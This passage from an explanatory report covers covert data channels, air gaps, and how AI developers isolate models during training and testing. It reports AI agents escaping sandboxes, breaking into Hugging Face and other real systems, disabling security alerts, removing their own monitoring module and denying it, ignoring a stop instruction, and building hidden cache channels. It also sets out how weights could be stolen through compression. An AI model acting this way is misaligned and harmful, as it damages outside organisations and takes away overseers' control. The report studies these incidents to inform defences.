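| Guri and colleagues' *DiskFiltration* | Hard-drive noise | 2 m | 180 bits a minute | Phone microphone | 23 minutes |
| Guri and colleagues' *Fansmitter* | Fan noise | 1 m at the top rate, 8 m at 10 bits a minute | 15 bits a minute | Phone microphone | 4.6 hours |

These channels suit small secrets. A one-megabyte document contains about 8,000,000 bits, so sending it at 1,000 bits a second would take about two hours and 13 minutes. It would take about a month using hard-drive noise and just over a year using fan noise. Model weights are usually far larger than one megabyte, so even the fastest of these channels is poorly suited to stealing them.

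Real transfers would take somewhat longer than the table shows, because some bits don't carry data and some arrive wrong. *COVID-bit* adds 16 bits of timing and error checking to every 32 bits of data, which lengthens the four seconds to about six. In *RAMBO*, 2% to 4% of bits were wrong at 3 metres and 1,000 bits a second, so about 80 to 160 bits of the key would be wrong and the key would not work. The malware could instead send at 100 bits a second, a rate at which Guri measured no errors even at 7 metres. The key would still take only 41 seconds.

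The range varied considerably between computers. In *COVID-bit*, two desktop computers produced a usable signal at 2 metres, but the signal from a third had almost disappeared into the noise at 60 centimetres. Guri also tested a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-power computer that is closer to many embedded devices than a desktop is. It sent 200 bits a second without errors, but only to a receiver right beside it. A pump controller might transmit just as weakly, and many small controllers have no fan or hard drive that could send data as sound.

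### Do these channels matter outside the laboratory?

Each of Guri's attacks needs malware already running on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby, and both are hard to arrange. The 17 cases that ESET reviewed show that capable attackers can get the malware in. But an attacker who does this with a USB stick can usually bring the data out the same way, and copying a one-megabyte document to a stick takes well under a second. A covert channel is therefore most useful where nothing writable leaves the isolated side, for example because technicians write-protect every stick and data enters through an inward diode. Organisations this strict probably also restrict phones and visitors, which makes it harder to get a receiver close enough.

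Getting a receiver near the computer is the harder requirement. An employee or visitor could carry one in, but a person within two metres of a computer could often photograph the screen instead. A covert channel is better than a photograph only if the secret never appears on the screen, as with most encryption keys, or if the person can't enter the room. Guri considers the second case, in which a visitor waits in the corridor with a phone on the other side of the wall.

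An attacker who has infected an employee's phone could also use it as the receiver without the employee knowing. The attacker then needs no accomplice, and a phone is much easier to infect than an isolated computer. However, only the sound channels work with a phone with no added hardware, and the two that need no speakers in the isolated computer are the slowest in the table. The fast channels need either a software-defined radio or a small antenna in the phone's headphone socket, and many current phones no longer have that socket.

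Up to December 2021, ESET had found no actual or suspected case of malware that used a physical covert channel of this sort. There had been alleged sightings, such as in 2013, when security researchers claimed to have found malware, nicknamed BadBIOS, that passed data between isolated laptops by ultrasound. But ESET knew of no case that had been publicly analysed and peer-reviewed. The GoldenJackal attacks, which came to light later, also used USB sticks.

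A lack of known cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for ordinary malware, because security firms find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 sets of malware had been active for years before anyone exposed them. A radio signal also leaves no file on a USB stick for an investigator to find. On the other hand, ESET knows of three of the 17 only from the Vault 7 leaks, internal documents that WikiLeaks published and attributed to the US Central Intelligence Agency. These three also relied on USB sticks. If an agency with that much money and skill used sticks, the exotic channels were probably not worth the effort in most operations.

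### Defences and what they cost

Distance is the most dependable defence against covert channels, because it works without anyone knowing which channel the malware uses. NATO and American standards require organisations to keep equipment that handles secrets apart from other electronics, and a sensitive site can ban phones and microphones from the room. This mainly requires space, with some inconvenience for staff. Two or three metres would have been enough against hard-drive noise and, with the phone or laptop receivers that Guri used, against *COVID-bit*. But the memory signal arrived without errors at 7 metres, and a phone could pick up fan noise at 8. These were the longest distances the researchers tried, so a safe distance for those channels is longer. The speaker test reached almost 20 metres, so removing the speakers is better than relying on distance.

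Removing a part permanently closes the channel that depends on it. A computer without speakers cannot send ultrasound, and replacing the hard drive with solid-state storage, which has no moving parts, eliminates hard-drive noise. Fans are harder to remove. Quieter fans reduce the range but still make some noise, and water cooling is expensive to install across many computers. Owners cannot remove the memory or the power supply because a computer needs both to run.

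Shielding can contain radio waves. Guri found that copper foil one millimetre thick blocked the signal from a computer's memory. An organisation can also buy a metal enclosure for one computer or line a whole room, but he considers this too costly for wide use. An enclosure that stops radio waves may still let other signals through, and researchers have proposed using low-frequency magnetic fields to leak data from shielded computers. Shielding also doesn't stop someone from carrying a USB stick in or out.

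Monitoring for leaks works poorly. Security software could look for programs that use memory or the processor in unusual patterns. But when Guri tested several ways to monitor memory, all of them raised many false alarms, because hundreds of legitimate processes use memory all the time. Watching the processor closely enough to catch *COVID-bit* would slow the computer badly. Instruments that detect unexpected radio signals or noise don't slow the computer, but they also raise false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

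Owners can try to drown out or weaken the signal instead. Random memory activity disrupts the *RAMBO* signal, but it slows legitimate work, and malware with enough control over the computer can switch it off. A radio jammer can interfere with other equipment. Guri also tried locking the processor at a fixed speed. Lowering the speed from 4.8 to 1 gigahertz cut the signal from 35 to 15 decibels above the noise, a hundredfold drop in relative power. The signal was still detectable, and the computer ran much slower.

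Running suspicious software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, does not close these channels. *RAMBO* still worked inside one with fewer than 1% of bits wrong, and *COVID-bit* lost only some signal strength. *COVID-bit* also works without administrator rights, so restricting user permissions would not prevent it.

ESET advises organisations to defend first against the methods that attackers have actually used, and only then against covert channels. This is clearly right for the water utility. To stop the pumps, an attacker has to get into the network but doesn't have to get data out, so the utility should spend its money on finding modems, controlling USB sticks and keeping maintenance laptops clean. The manufacturer of the pump controller has more reason to pay for distance and shielding around the computer that holds its private signing key. The key is only a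 few thousand bits long, and anyone who copies it can sign firmware that the manufacturer's controllers will accept.

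## Cutting AI models off from the internet during training and testing

An AI developer that tests a model's hacking skills has to stop the model from getting out as well as block outsiders, while staff still work with it every day. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got online during tests that should have been offline and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies cut back live internet access in the autumn. They built network isolation, which falls short of an air gap.

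### Why sandboxes kept some connections

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If the task is to repair a program, the model has to run code to check whether the repair works. That code might delete files by mistake, and in a test of hacking skills it is meant to be harmful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that run the model's actions and limit their effects. Models in training also need closer confinement than released ones because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, they may not have finished their safety training.

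For some tasks OpenAI switched off the sandbox's internet access, but cutting every connection would have made much of the work impossible. Most programs depend on software packages that other people wrote, so the company let sandboxes install packages from an internal server, which downloaded them from the internet. Like a plant's buffer network, the server sat between the sandbox and the internet, so the sandbox had no direct route out. Models learning to search the web also needed something to search, and the sandboxes relied on shared services, such as those that record results and check logins.

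These connections are hard to control because so many people are involved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's answer to members of the public who asked why the company didn't simply unplug its models. The engineer wrote that training uses many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Any of those changes could open a connection, much as a contractor can add an undocumented modem to a pumping station.

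### July 2026: out through a permitted service

In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to be offline reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server they were allowed to use. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products. Once online, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

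An agent had first got online during training, through the package server, on 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access late that month. But the leaders who handled a security incident on the server on 5 July did not know that agents were also using it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and by 8 July agents were online again. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

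OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had read online that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

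OpenAI also argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the released product. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

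An air gap around the cluster would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages through the package server or taking over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as they did between 13 and 19 July. Those steps needed only connections between machines on the same side of the gap.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed some shared services and redesigned its network so that breaking into a single service should no longer give access to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the training and testing it covers.

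### Irregular's tests: online by mistake

At Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models could reach it without having to break out. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access.

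OpenAI (2026), describing tests by outside partners, says Irregular notified it on 29 July. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. It got in through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had started checking its own records a few days earlier. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have got online, and found three incidents across six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but the consequences were serious:

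- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a security company's scanning system installed the package automatically, after which the code stole credentials and reached more of that company's systems.
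- An unreleased research model could not find its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of its run, it identified a cloud account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. Tarre describes the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so each may have thought the other had closed the connection.

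Better sandbox software would have helped OpenAI in July but would have done little for Irregular, because its boundary was missing. Irregular needed someone to spend a few seconds before each run checking that the test machine could not reach an outside address. Telling the models that they were offline protected no one and probably did harm, because they treated the real systems they met as part of the exercise. Even so, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic as blaming the models' behaviour as well as "a failure of operational security". The research model's decision to stop supports that view, since it shows that a model could sometimes recognise that it had left the exercise.

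### Anthropic's restriction of 9 October

On 9 October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations because of how its models had behaved during ordinary web tasks, for which they had deliberately been given internet access. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a model that hit an error in a university's online tool and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Another model was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it anyway. In a separate run, a model sent the police an invented tip, which their system flagged as spam. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that such behaviour also occurred when Anthropic's staff used Claude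 in their own work.

Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the break-ins, with minimal effects on the outside world. But they suggest that other tests besides hacking tests may need isolation. The company moved some evaluations offline and dropped others. It also built tools to detect and block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, they blocked every reported case, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, the restriction will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control and track its agents.

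### How OpenAI's offline environment works

OpenAI described its own restriction on 23 October. It covers the training of its most advanced models and most of its evaluations, so it is broader than Anthropic's, which covers evaluations. The models still have to learn to use the web, because many of them will run agents that browse and operate applications for customers. OpenAI therefore built an offline environment, which works roughly as follows, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026):

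1. The company collects web pages in advance, indexes them so that a model can search them, and stores the copies.
2. The model receives a task in a sandbox that contains a browser, coding tools and other software.
3. When the model searches or follows a link, it gets a stored page.
4. If it fills in a form or presses a button, it can change at most the copy, and the real website receives nothing.
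5. Filters block requests to the live internet, and the model can exchange messages only with agents that OpenAI has approved.
6. Monitoring software watches for dangerous activity and should stop the run if it finds any.

The stored collection cannot contain everything, and its gaps affect safety as well as training. On 20 September, a research model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model reached a public chatbot through a misconfigured service that looks up internet addresses, and asked it for help. The July incident also involved models that could not solve their tasks. Missing pages can make a task unsolvable, so an offline environment may give a model more reason to look for a way to reach the internet.

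OpenAI says it is trying to address this in training by making more use of scoring that rewards a model for reporting a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce the incentive to escape, though a model would have to correctly distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

OpenAI's offline environment already existed at the time of the September lapse, since the company's statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, says the model found a way "outside of this offline world". The lapse is therefore direct evidence of how well the environment worked. The stored pages worked as intended, but a supporting service left a gap in the boundary. Some reports instead present the environment as a response to the lapse. For example, *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* says that later security tests prompted the company to adopt it.

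The alarm worked better than in July. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and that a reviewer began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for almost two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out real danger within 30 minutes. The delay did no known harm this time, but in July agents needed only about a day to go from running code on Hugging Face's servers to gaining high-level access to several of its clusters.

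### What the red team found

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the lapse and resumed on 1 October, but it will not resume training the model that got out. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of its own systems (red-teaming). It gave the agents code and configuration details that a real intruder would have to discover. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

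The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes, and they made some progress on each. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for performance measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the red team found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". The agents also broke out of virtual machines and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

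Agents in separate virtual machines also passed test secrets to each other through the hardware they shared. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) notes that OpenAI had mostly pointed the agents to such channels or told them how to communicate, and that most of the channels were slow. The result is therefore better evidence that capable agents can build these channels when asked than that they would do so unprompted. These channels need a shared machine, unlike the radio and sound signals described earlier, so running each agent on its own hardware would close them. That would cost more, because developers save money by running many sandboxes on one machine.

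OpenAI concludes that the red team found no route to the internet that it could easily exploit while evading the company's monitors. This can be true even if the team found flaws in nearly every connected service, but it makes the monitors essential, because the flaws can be exploited if the monitors miss something or nobody acts on an alert.

According to Clubic, two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring in early October while doing internal programming work. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that their trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*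 (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI patched the flaws the red team found, tightened its network rules and sent fixes to the makers of the affected software. It now requires similar red-teaming before deciding whether advanced training can go ahead. The requirement is useful, but a red team can find only the flaws that current models can find, and OpenAI expects that stronger models may discover unknown ones.

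### How this differs from an air gap

OpenAI says complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. The table compares OpenAI's arrangement, as the company and the press described it in October, with a full air gap around the same equipment.

| | OpenAI's offline environment | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can browse | Stored web pages | Stored web pages |
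| Researchers | Direct experiments remotely | Work at terminals inside the gap |
| Computing cluster | Has filtered links to outside networks | Has no link to a less trusted network |
| Measurements, logging and authentication | Keep some outside connections | Run entirely inside the gap |
| What blocks a route out | Software, configuration and monitoring | The absence of a connection |

The two would differ little for a model as long as everything worked. But with an air gap, the wrong setting that gave a model a way out on 20 September would not have exposed an outside network, because none would have been connected.

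OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sounds stricter than the company's earlier account. It describes network perimeters that cut an entire cluster off from the internet. The company may have removed the remaining connections since October, or it may mean that the cluster has no general internet access but a few approved services still pass through the perimeter. If staff still direct experiments from their offices, the second reading is more likely, and the cluster is still not air-gapped.

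### Sealed test sites or realistic tests?

Some experts want developers to test models for dangerous skills only at fully sealed sites. Dan Lahav of Irregular and others reply that realistic tests may need controlled internet access. Irregular makes money from such tests and has an interest in keeping them practical, but the argument deserves an answer. A real attacker can download tools and look up documentation, so a model that can't do so in the test may look weaker than it is, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

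The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, acted on this reasoning in July. It gave models live internet access so they could find their own tools, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. The models had permission to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the Institute found 19 events in which models exceeded this permission, for example by registering accounts with outside companies. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the testing. The Institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

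This case gives some support to both sides. The test revealed how the models behave with a real connection, which a sealed site could not have shown so directly. But the models did not need the unauthorised actions to complete the exercise, so that part of the measurement did not require a live connection. The test was also loosely controlled. The instructions listed the systems the models must leave alone but did not cover how they could use the open internet, which the Institute considers a possible cause of the unauthorised actions. The test began on 25 July, and staff discovered the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

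Testers can get much of the realism they want without a live connection. They can bring in hacking tools and documentation beforehand, through a transfer station like the one a water utility uses for firmware, and add missing items on request. Each request would take time, and a tester might refuse or overlook a tool that a real attacker would have used, in which case the results would somewhat understate the model's hacking ability. Testers could partly correct for this by supplying more tools than an attacker is likely to find.

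Testing how a model behaves towards real websites is harder offline. A stored copy of the university's tool might never have produced the error that led Claude to attack the server. A model may also act differently if it can tell that a site is a copy, or learn from months of practice on copies that submitting a form has no consequences. These are good reasons to run some tests on the live web, provided that safeguards are working, the model can reach only a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, and testers have tried out an automatic stop. They don't justify connecting a model whose safeguards are off. For tests of hacking skills, the sealed site seems the better default.

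### Is an air gap worth it for one company?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that developers should air-gap their data centres. According to Clubic and InfoCom, he told Fortune that research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres, in places such as Iowa. He also questioned whether the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The first point is right about the burden but somewhat overstates the limits on where people could work. An isolated network can cover more than one building if a dedicated line joins them and nothing at either end connects to the internet, so researchers could use terminals in a secure office far from the data centre. They still could not work from an ordinary laptop, and every file they needed would have to pass through a transfer station. With thousands of researchers changing the training environments,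 the delays would add up quickly. A larger sealed network also has more places where someone could make an unapproved connection.

Data diodes could remove part of the burden of isolation, as they can in a plant. An outward diode could carry measurements and logs to staff, and a model could not receive a chatbot's answers through it. An inward diode could deliver software packages. Staff would still need a two-way link to steer an experiment, and the company would have to control what data reaches the outward diode, especially if model weights are on the same network.

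Adler's point about acting alone applies more to the drawbacks of air-gapping than to its benefits. A company that air-gaps its data centres while its competitors do not will probably develop models more slowly, and it will not contain its competitors' models. But its own models will no longer be able to break into a company like Hugging Face over the internet, whatever anyone else does. Most of that benefit goes to outsiders, which may explain why a single company would hesitate to air-gap its data centres alone, and is also a reason for a common rule. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their weaker restrictions within two weeks of each other, so neither faces the drawbacks of those entirely alone.

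The alternative to an air gap is also expensive. OpenAI has paused training twice, run a large red-teaming effort and added monitoring that raises the computing cost of the work it covers by roughly a fifth. Since July it has also had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A sealed data centre would still need monitoring inside, and without a cost estimate for an air gap it is hard to say which approach is more expensive.

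Adler's objection is most convincing for whole data centres where thousands of people work on training. It is much less convincing for a small sealed site for hacking tests, which would need far fewer staff and could hold its own copies of the software and web pages. Developers could start with the tests in which they switch off a model's safeguards.

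## Running AI on disconnected equipment

Most customers use a finished AI model over the internet, on servers that the developer runs or rents. A model can also run on equipment that never goes online, such as a small model inside a device, like the fault-detecting model on the pump controller, or a large one on servers in a government or company data centre. In both cases, the customer's data can stay on site, and the developer can't monitor the model after delivering it.

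### Small models inside devices

A model's size largely determines where it can run. A model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights takes up 3 gigabytes and fits on a phone or a modest industrial computer, while one with 1.8 trillion takes up 3.6 terabytes and needs racks of specialised processors. A model that only detects unusual vibrations in a pump can be far smaller than either.

Loading a small model onto an isolated computer takes little more than a USB stick. *Microsoft Foundry Local* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains how to do it with Microsoft's program for running models on a user's own machine. On a connected computer, the user copies the model's folder, a file of model details and an offline installer to the stick. On the isolated computer, the user runs the installer and copies the model to the disk. The on-device program does not require a subscription to Microsoft's cloud,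 according to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*

Small models are less capable than large ones. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen2 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The version with 1.5 billion weights answered 56.5% of questions correctly and the version with 7 billion answered 70.5%, while guessing would score about 25%. They also compressed the larger version with AQLM, a method that stores each weight in fewer bits. At about 2.3 bits per weight, it took up about 2 gigabytes and scored 60.3%, which is higher than the uncompressed small version. At 1.5 bits, its score fell to 34%.

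Both versions are small compared with the leading hosted models, so the gap between a device and a hosted service is probably wider than these 14 points. That gap matters for a general assistant but much less for the pump's fault detector, which doesn't need to answer exam-style questions.

### Large models on disconnected servers

TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, including air-gapped sites. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early adopters. By April 2026, Google also supported its faster, cheaper Flash models for air-gapped customers, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). Microsoft (2026) has launched a competing service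 for running large models on fully disconnected servers, though its documentation describes the model-serving part as a preview that customers must request.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how the product is delivered. Google first surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a hardware maker ships the equipment already installed in racks. Someone with internet access then downloads the software, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive to the site and uploads the files. Staff check the files against a published checksum, using either SHA256 or MD5. SHA256 is the better choice because researchers have long been able to make two different files with the same MD5 value. Staff also need to bring the manuals, since they can't look anything up online.

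Operators can easily leave out the model itself when they copy AI software to an isolated network. Microsoft notes that ready-made packages for language models typically contain the program that runs the model but not the weights, which the program downloads when it starts. That download fails on an isolated network, so SUSE, a software company with a similar product, instructs customers to download the models along with the other files before the transfer.

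Updates follow the same route as the original software. Google manages the software for customers of its connected version, but air-gapped customers have to bring in each new release themselves. Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment* describes an "expansion pack" of bundled software that staff download and import. A later section covers how the isolated side checks that an update is genuine and recent.

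Licences are harder to enforce offline because a disconnected server can't check with the vendor whether the customer has paid. Google Cloud's list of things to bring does not include a licence file. A vendor can rely on the contract, or supply a licence that expires unless staff carry in a renewal. An expiry date would be risky for a water utility that had cut its connections in an emergency, because the licence would have to outlast the weeks to months of isolation that CISA wants operators to plan for.

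### What the customer and the developer lose

A disconnected model has no information newer than its training data except what staff bring in. If the pump controller's maker publishes a warning about a new flaw, a hosted model with web search could find it the same day. The utility could load such warnings onto a local server for the disconnected model to search, but each one has to pass through the transfer station.

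A document such as a manual could also contain hidden text that instructs the model to give false advice, and the station's malware scanner would miss it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say organisations should hold all outside data in a staging area until software and a person have checked it for such content. They concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

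Without online tools, an agent can't order a spare part or query a supplier's database. It can still use tools on its own network, and Sambi describes agents that write code and analyse data entirely within the customer's boundary. Losing online tools therefore limits work that involves other organisations much more than work on internal records.

The developer of a hosted model can look for misuse across all its customers and block an account. It cannot monitor a disconnected copy, so the customer has to do that. Google's product can log every request, which would help a ministry catch an employee who misuses the model. But only the ministry's own staff would read the logs, so they would not help if the ministry itself were misusing the model.

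Safety fixes arrive late for the same reason as other updates. If someone discovers a phrase that gets a model to ignore its safety training, the developer can soon filter it on its own servers, but a disconnected copy stays vulnerable until somebody brings in a new filter or new weights. The delay is less dangerous because outsiders can't type to the model, though an insider could still enter the phrase, or it could arrive in a planted document.

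Developers also lose the usage data that helps them improve a model. If the pump's fault detector raises a false alarm every cold morning, its maker won't find out unless a technician carries the records back. Secretive customers will probably refuse to share these records, so new versions may suit connected customers better.

Finally, the developer can't withdraw the model. In a comment to a US government agency on published weights, OpenAI quoted its earlier reasoning that hosting a model is "inherently safer" than releasing it in a way that prevents anyone from adjusting access later. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that when the company delayed an open model in 2025, one of its staff wrote, "This one can't be deprecated." Weights in an air-gapped product are less exposed than published ones, because the developer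 knows who holds them and can refuse further updates. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can only ask the customer to switch it off. The main safety decision therefore has to come before delivery. OpenAI's document on its work with other countries says that some advanced models may carry risks that rule out certain deployment environments.

### What the customer gains

Disconnected equipment appeals to governments mainly because it keeps their data private. Some can't legally or safely send their data abroad or to a cloud company. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends open models for these governments because they can run the models on their own equipment. An air gap protects the data further, since even a misconfigured program can't send it out.

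A local model also keeps working without a connection, so the pump's fault detector can go on checking for vibration during a network outage or while the utility has isolated the station. It can also help the customer that the developer can't withdraw the model, because a foreign government can't make the vendor switch it off during a dispute.

The attack surface is smaller too, because nobody on the internet can send the model requests or try stolen passwords on its login page. But the software around a large model is complicated, and it misses patches like any other isolated system.

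When a developer supplies a model to a disconnected customer, it creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal. RAND, a US research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that good security around one copy does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The customer guards the copy in an air-gapped product, and the owner of a device that runs a small model may be able to extract its weights.

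### Isolation as protection for model weights

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and proposed five security levels for developers. Level 4 requires four independent layers of security and special hardware that keeps the model's weights encrypted even while it is running. Level 5 is for systems that could plausibly resist most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. It requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, where strict transfer rules prevent even authorised staff from taking out large amounts of data.

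The isolation requirement does not cover copies in production use, which customers need to reach. RAND said that protecting those copies at Level 5 needed more research, and that no developer could achieve Level 5 in 2024. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

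Thiergart and colleagues have since published a preliminary draft of a standard for Level 5, written with security staff from AI companies. They want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft divides a developer's equipment into two parts:

- The outer network has no connection to outside networks. Researchers work on it, and it can include offices in other cities.
- Weight enclaves inside that network hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave stays within one building, runs only approved and signed programs, and has hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

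Two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect each link between buildings on the outer network. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a determined government. If the link runs over a telecoms company's cables, the air gap can be no more secure than the encryption.

Developers sometimes want to train one model across several data centres, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may make such training infeasible. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" even from the milder restrictions it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in.

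OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) argues that model weights differ from other valuable files because nearly all of their benefit to society comes from using them online. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, by contrast, can keep its keys offline for years. The post calls "airgap" an underspecified term and prefers flexible network isolation for the most sensitive work.

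The argument is sound for a service like ChatGPT, but weaker for other uses. Google's air-gapped customers evidently find some value in a model that is never online. OpenAI also counts use by its own researchers as online use, although researchers can reach a model over a private network. Thiergart and colleagues add that as models take over more AI research, more of their economic value will come from work inside the company. A developer could then isolate its most capable model and still get much of the benefit.

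### How narrow a connection has to be

An enclave needs some way to send out its results. A narrow connection can carry text while making the theft of a large file very slow. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on outgoing traffic that work this way. These controls can block unusual traffic, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that it would very likely detect a theft before the transfer was complete.

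The table shows how long it takes to copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at three speeds, and how the thief can shorten that time with two simple measures.

| Speed of the connection | One terabyte | Compressed to a sixteenth | Compressed and sent over ten such connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
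| 1,000 bits a second | 250 years | 16 years | 1.6 years |

Compression on this scale is realistic. Brown and colleagues reduced the smaller Qwen2 model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenfold reduction, which they round up to sixteen. After some retraining, its exam score was only 1.6 points lower. Companies that compress a model for everyday use have to keep it fast to run, but a thief can accept a slow and expensive recovery. In this case, the retraining used only about 0.01% as much data as the original training. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression is less certain because it rests largely on how closely the compressed weights of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, matched the originals, without a full test of whether the model still worked well.

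A limit on connection speed that protects a one-terabyte model does little to protect a smaller one. A 10-gigabyte model would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 22 hours. Developers would also have to tighten the limit if they learned to build equally capable models with fewer weights.

Parallel paths matter most for a model that serves the public. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has broken into the servers of a hosted model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to fake accounts. The number of days needed is

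T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

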